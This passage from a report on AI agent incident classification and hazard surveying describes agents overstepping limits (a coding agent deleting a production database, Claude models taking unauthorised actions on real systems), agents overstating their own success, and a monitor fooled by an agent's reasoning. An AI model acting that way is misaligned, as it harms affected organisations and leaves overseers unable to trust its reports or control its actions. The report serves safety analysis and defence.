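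The registry can't give accident rates either, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without an accident. Suppose one company's agent has 20 reported accidents in 10 million runs, and another company's has five in 100,000. The second agent has a quarter as many reports but is 25 times as likely to have a reported accident on any run. Using these figures to compare actual accident rates would also assume that both companies disclose the same share of their accidents.

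The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Real harm appears in 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems and 8% of those for assistants. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the assistant records are reported weaknesses and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure classes, using all 487 records, the shares with real harm ranged only from 34% to 45%.

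The registry is more useful for checking whether a taxonomy or benchmark has left out a class of events. Of the 81 harmful records, 34 had no attacker, but all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents, involve an attacker's instructions. This difference supports the impression from the published taxonomies that ordinary accidents get too little attention, although it doesn't show how common such accidents are.

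The registry contains little about the agents' surroundings. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 records, and too few sources state the agent's authority or whether its action was reversible. These features mattered most in the PocketOS incident. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-generated entry, records the types of harm and the industries (including "Real estate", although PocketOS serves car-rental firms), but has no field for what the credential gave access to. Anyone who wants to revise an environmental taxonomy has to go back to the original accounts.

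### Unsolved problems of classification

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out several unsettled questions about incidents, including whether a near miss counts as one. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, but the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that occurred. If Anthropic's models had found the open connection and stopped, the environment would have been just as dangerous, but there might have been no incident to report. Surveyors need reports of near misses, which reveal hazards before they cause harm. Other high-risk industries routinely collect these reports, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

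It is also unclear how to count repeated failures. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, which Anthropic counts as one incident rather than four.

It is difficult to make categories mutually exclusive and exhaustive without making them too broad to be informative, as Anthropic's own account shows. In July, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September, after more analysis, it attributed them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. A database that allowed only one cause per incident would have had to recategorize them all, although the events had not changed. Allowing several labels is better because both causes can be true.

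Classifying incidents by harm can also group them differently from classifying them by environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The harm may look similar to that in Anthropic's tests, but a check for unexpected connections would have prevented only the accidents in Anthropic's tests.

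Sidhu and colleagues ask how categories can keep up with technology without changing so often that old and new records can't be compared. Suppose the design firm splits "agent error" into "wrong location" and "other" in July, then records 15 "wrong location" accidents by December. To find out whether these accidents are becoming more common, someone would have to reread the reports from January to June. The firm should keep the old labels alongside the new ones and add the new labels to at least a sample of the earlier reports.

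A revision can change a taxonomy considerably. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) compared an existing taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk with 9,705 incident entries from three databases. They added four categories for what organisations and others did after incidents, including legal action and denial. Subcategories of these four received 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the database. The original taxonomy lacked these categories partly because it had a different purpose, and a list of ways to reduce risk had no reason to include denial. The result still shows how much a list drawn up in advance can omit when used to describe real events.

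### When to survey again, and who would notice

A firm shouldn't wait for an accident before it revises its survey. Four kinds of change should prompt a new one, shown here for the design firm's disk agent:

| Change | Example | Who would probably notice | What to survey again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent gets a web browser | Whoever installs it | The sites it can reach and who can write on them |
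| New permission | An administrator widens the agent's account | The administrator | Everything the account now opens |
| New data source | A client shares a folder | The project manager | Links, credentials and text from outsiders |
| New neighbouring agent | The accounts department starts using an invoicing agent | Perhaps nobody who looks after the disk agent | Files that both agents use |

Only part of the survey needs repeating after each change. The people who make these changes may not know that they affect an agent, so the firm needs one person who is responsible for the survey and is told about all four kinds of change. Third-party skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load, deserve particular attention because they can add a tool and text written by an outsider at the same time.

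Changes can also come from outside the firm. Railway changed how deletion works for all its customers, which made an old worksheet entry out of date even if the customer had changed nothing. That change made deletion safer, but a provider could also remove a safeguard.

Developers and affected organisations have been poor at noticing incidents. One of the Anthropic incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found the problem only in July, when it reviewed its tests after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't detected the intrusions. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and missed the January case. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

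Automated monitoring helps but doesn't catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and monitors reported the rest. AI developers' published safety frameworks offer little guidance on finding new types of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers and gave nearly all of them 0% for identifying new risk domains. That review concerns broad dangers such as biological weapons, but a company with no process for identifying new dangers of that kind is unlikely to have one for narrower hazards such as forgotten credentials.

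The design firm could run a nightly program that lists credentials, links, scheduled jobs and outside connections, and reports what changed since the day before. This would catch new examples of known types. For an unknown type, the firm should add a category after one serious accident rather than wait for five sources, as VERA does. It should also stop relying on old logs at that point, because the replay method in *agent-risk* assumes the environment stays the same.

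### Finding hazards while the agent works

Even a nightly check can miss something that appears during the day. Dogramadzi and colleagues thought that a dependable advanced robot would have to detect new features of its environment while operating, investigate them and work out how to stay safe around them. They suggested storing the ESHA guide words in the robot's knowledge base so that it could extend its designers' analysis.

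Language-model agents can read guide words, which makes the idea more practical than it was in 2014. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) defines the hazards such an agent would have to recognise. Let I be the instruction, K the agent's general knowledge and O what it observes. The function h is 1 if the information is enough to conclude that carrying out the instruction is unsafe, and 0 if it isn't. A risk is *environment-grounded* when:

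h(I, K) = 0 and h(I, K, O) = 1

For example, "turn on the switch" sounds harmless until the agent sees that the switch powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder version in which no single observation reveals the danger. In one task, an agent books a spa session for a client. According to one page, the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and according to another, the session is in a 40 °C hot tub. The benchmark has 600 such scenarios, each with a harmless counterpart that differs in one fact.

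General-purpose agents built on open-weight models and several commercial ones completed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The agents had nearly always opened the page that contained the decisive fact. With reasoning switched on, they often wrote down the conflict but still confirmed the booking. One DeepSeek model did this in more than 80% of its harmful runs.

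Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol did much better, taking harmful actions in at most 3.6% of runs. But three of the five configurations of these models completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless twin tasks. GPT-6.1-sol at low effort had the best balance, with harmful actions in 3.6% of runs and 83.6% of the harmless tasks completed, which shows that an agent can be cautious and still useful.

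Robots show a similar gap between recognising a hazard and acting on it. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested image-and-text agents in 91 simulated household scenes with hazards. Most recognised the risk when asked, but few refused while carrying out a task. In about half of the harmful episodes, the agents never mentioned the hazard or the person in danger. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) separates these two failures in agents that use third-party skills, calling them "unaware risky execution" and "aware but still executes". The distinction is useful because guide words might help when an agent is unaware of the risk, but an agent that is aware and still proceeds needs something that stops the action.

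Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured how much ordinary hazards disrupt an agent's work. They took 618 tasks and planted up to four hazards in the surroundings of each:

- a request from someone with no authority to change the task
- an instruction hidden in a record
- text that invites the agent to change an app outside its task
- an error that doesn't say whether an action went through

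Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all the hazards were present. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. The third hazard resembles the PocketOS accident in that nothing blocks the agent from making a change its task doesn't require. The success rates don't show how often agents recognised a hazard. The share of runs flagged for overstating success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%, so a firm shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of the hazards it encountered.

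Anthropic's analysis suggests that an agent may misjudge its surroundings partly because it interprets evidence differently in the middle of a task. Researchers showed each result from the Mythos 5 incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the session. The copies classed 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of its actions.

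A firm could use this result by having a second model do the survey, showing it the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning. The reasoning is withheld because one of Anthropic's newer monitors read the reasoning from the incident and accepted the claim that everything was simulated. The second model could work through the survey's categories whenever a new file, site or credential appeared. The firm would have to measure false alarms, since people soon ignore a checker that objects to every new file.

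The checker's warnings may not be enough to stop an agent. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident and reminded the model which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A 30% failure rate is still far too high for a safeguard, so a fixed rule should block the action until a person has dealt with the warning, much as SafeGate defers when no template fits.

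Some hazards don't appear in the agent's observations. An agent can't tell from a storage volume's name whether deleting it takes effect immediately, so h(I, K, O) can be 0 even though the action is unsafe. The agent or its checker has to look for the missing fact, for example in the provider's documentation. *SEAM* includes scenarios where the decisive fact is in an email that the task gives no reason to open, but Zhou, Xiong and colleagues leave these out of their main results. A surveyor has to open that email, so the published rates probably understate how hard a surveyor's job is.
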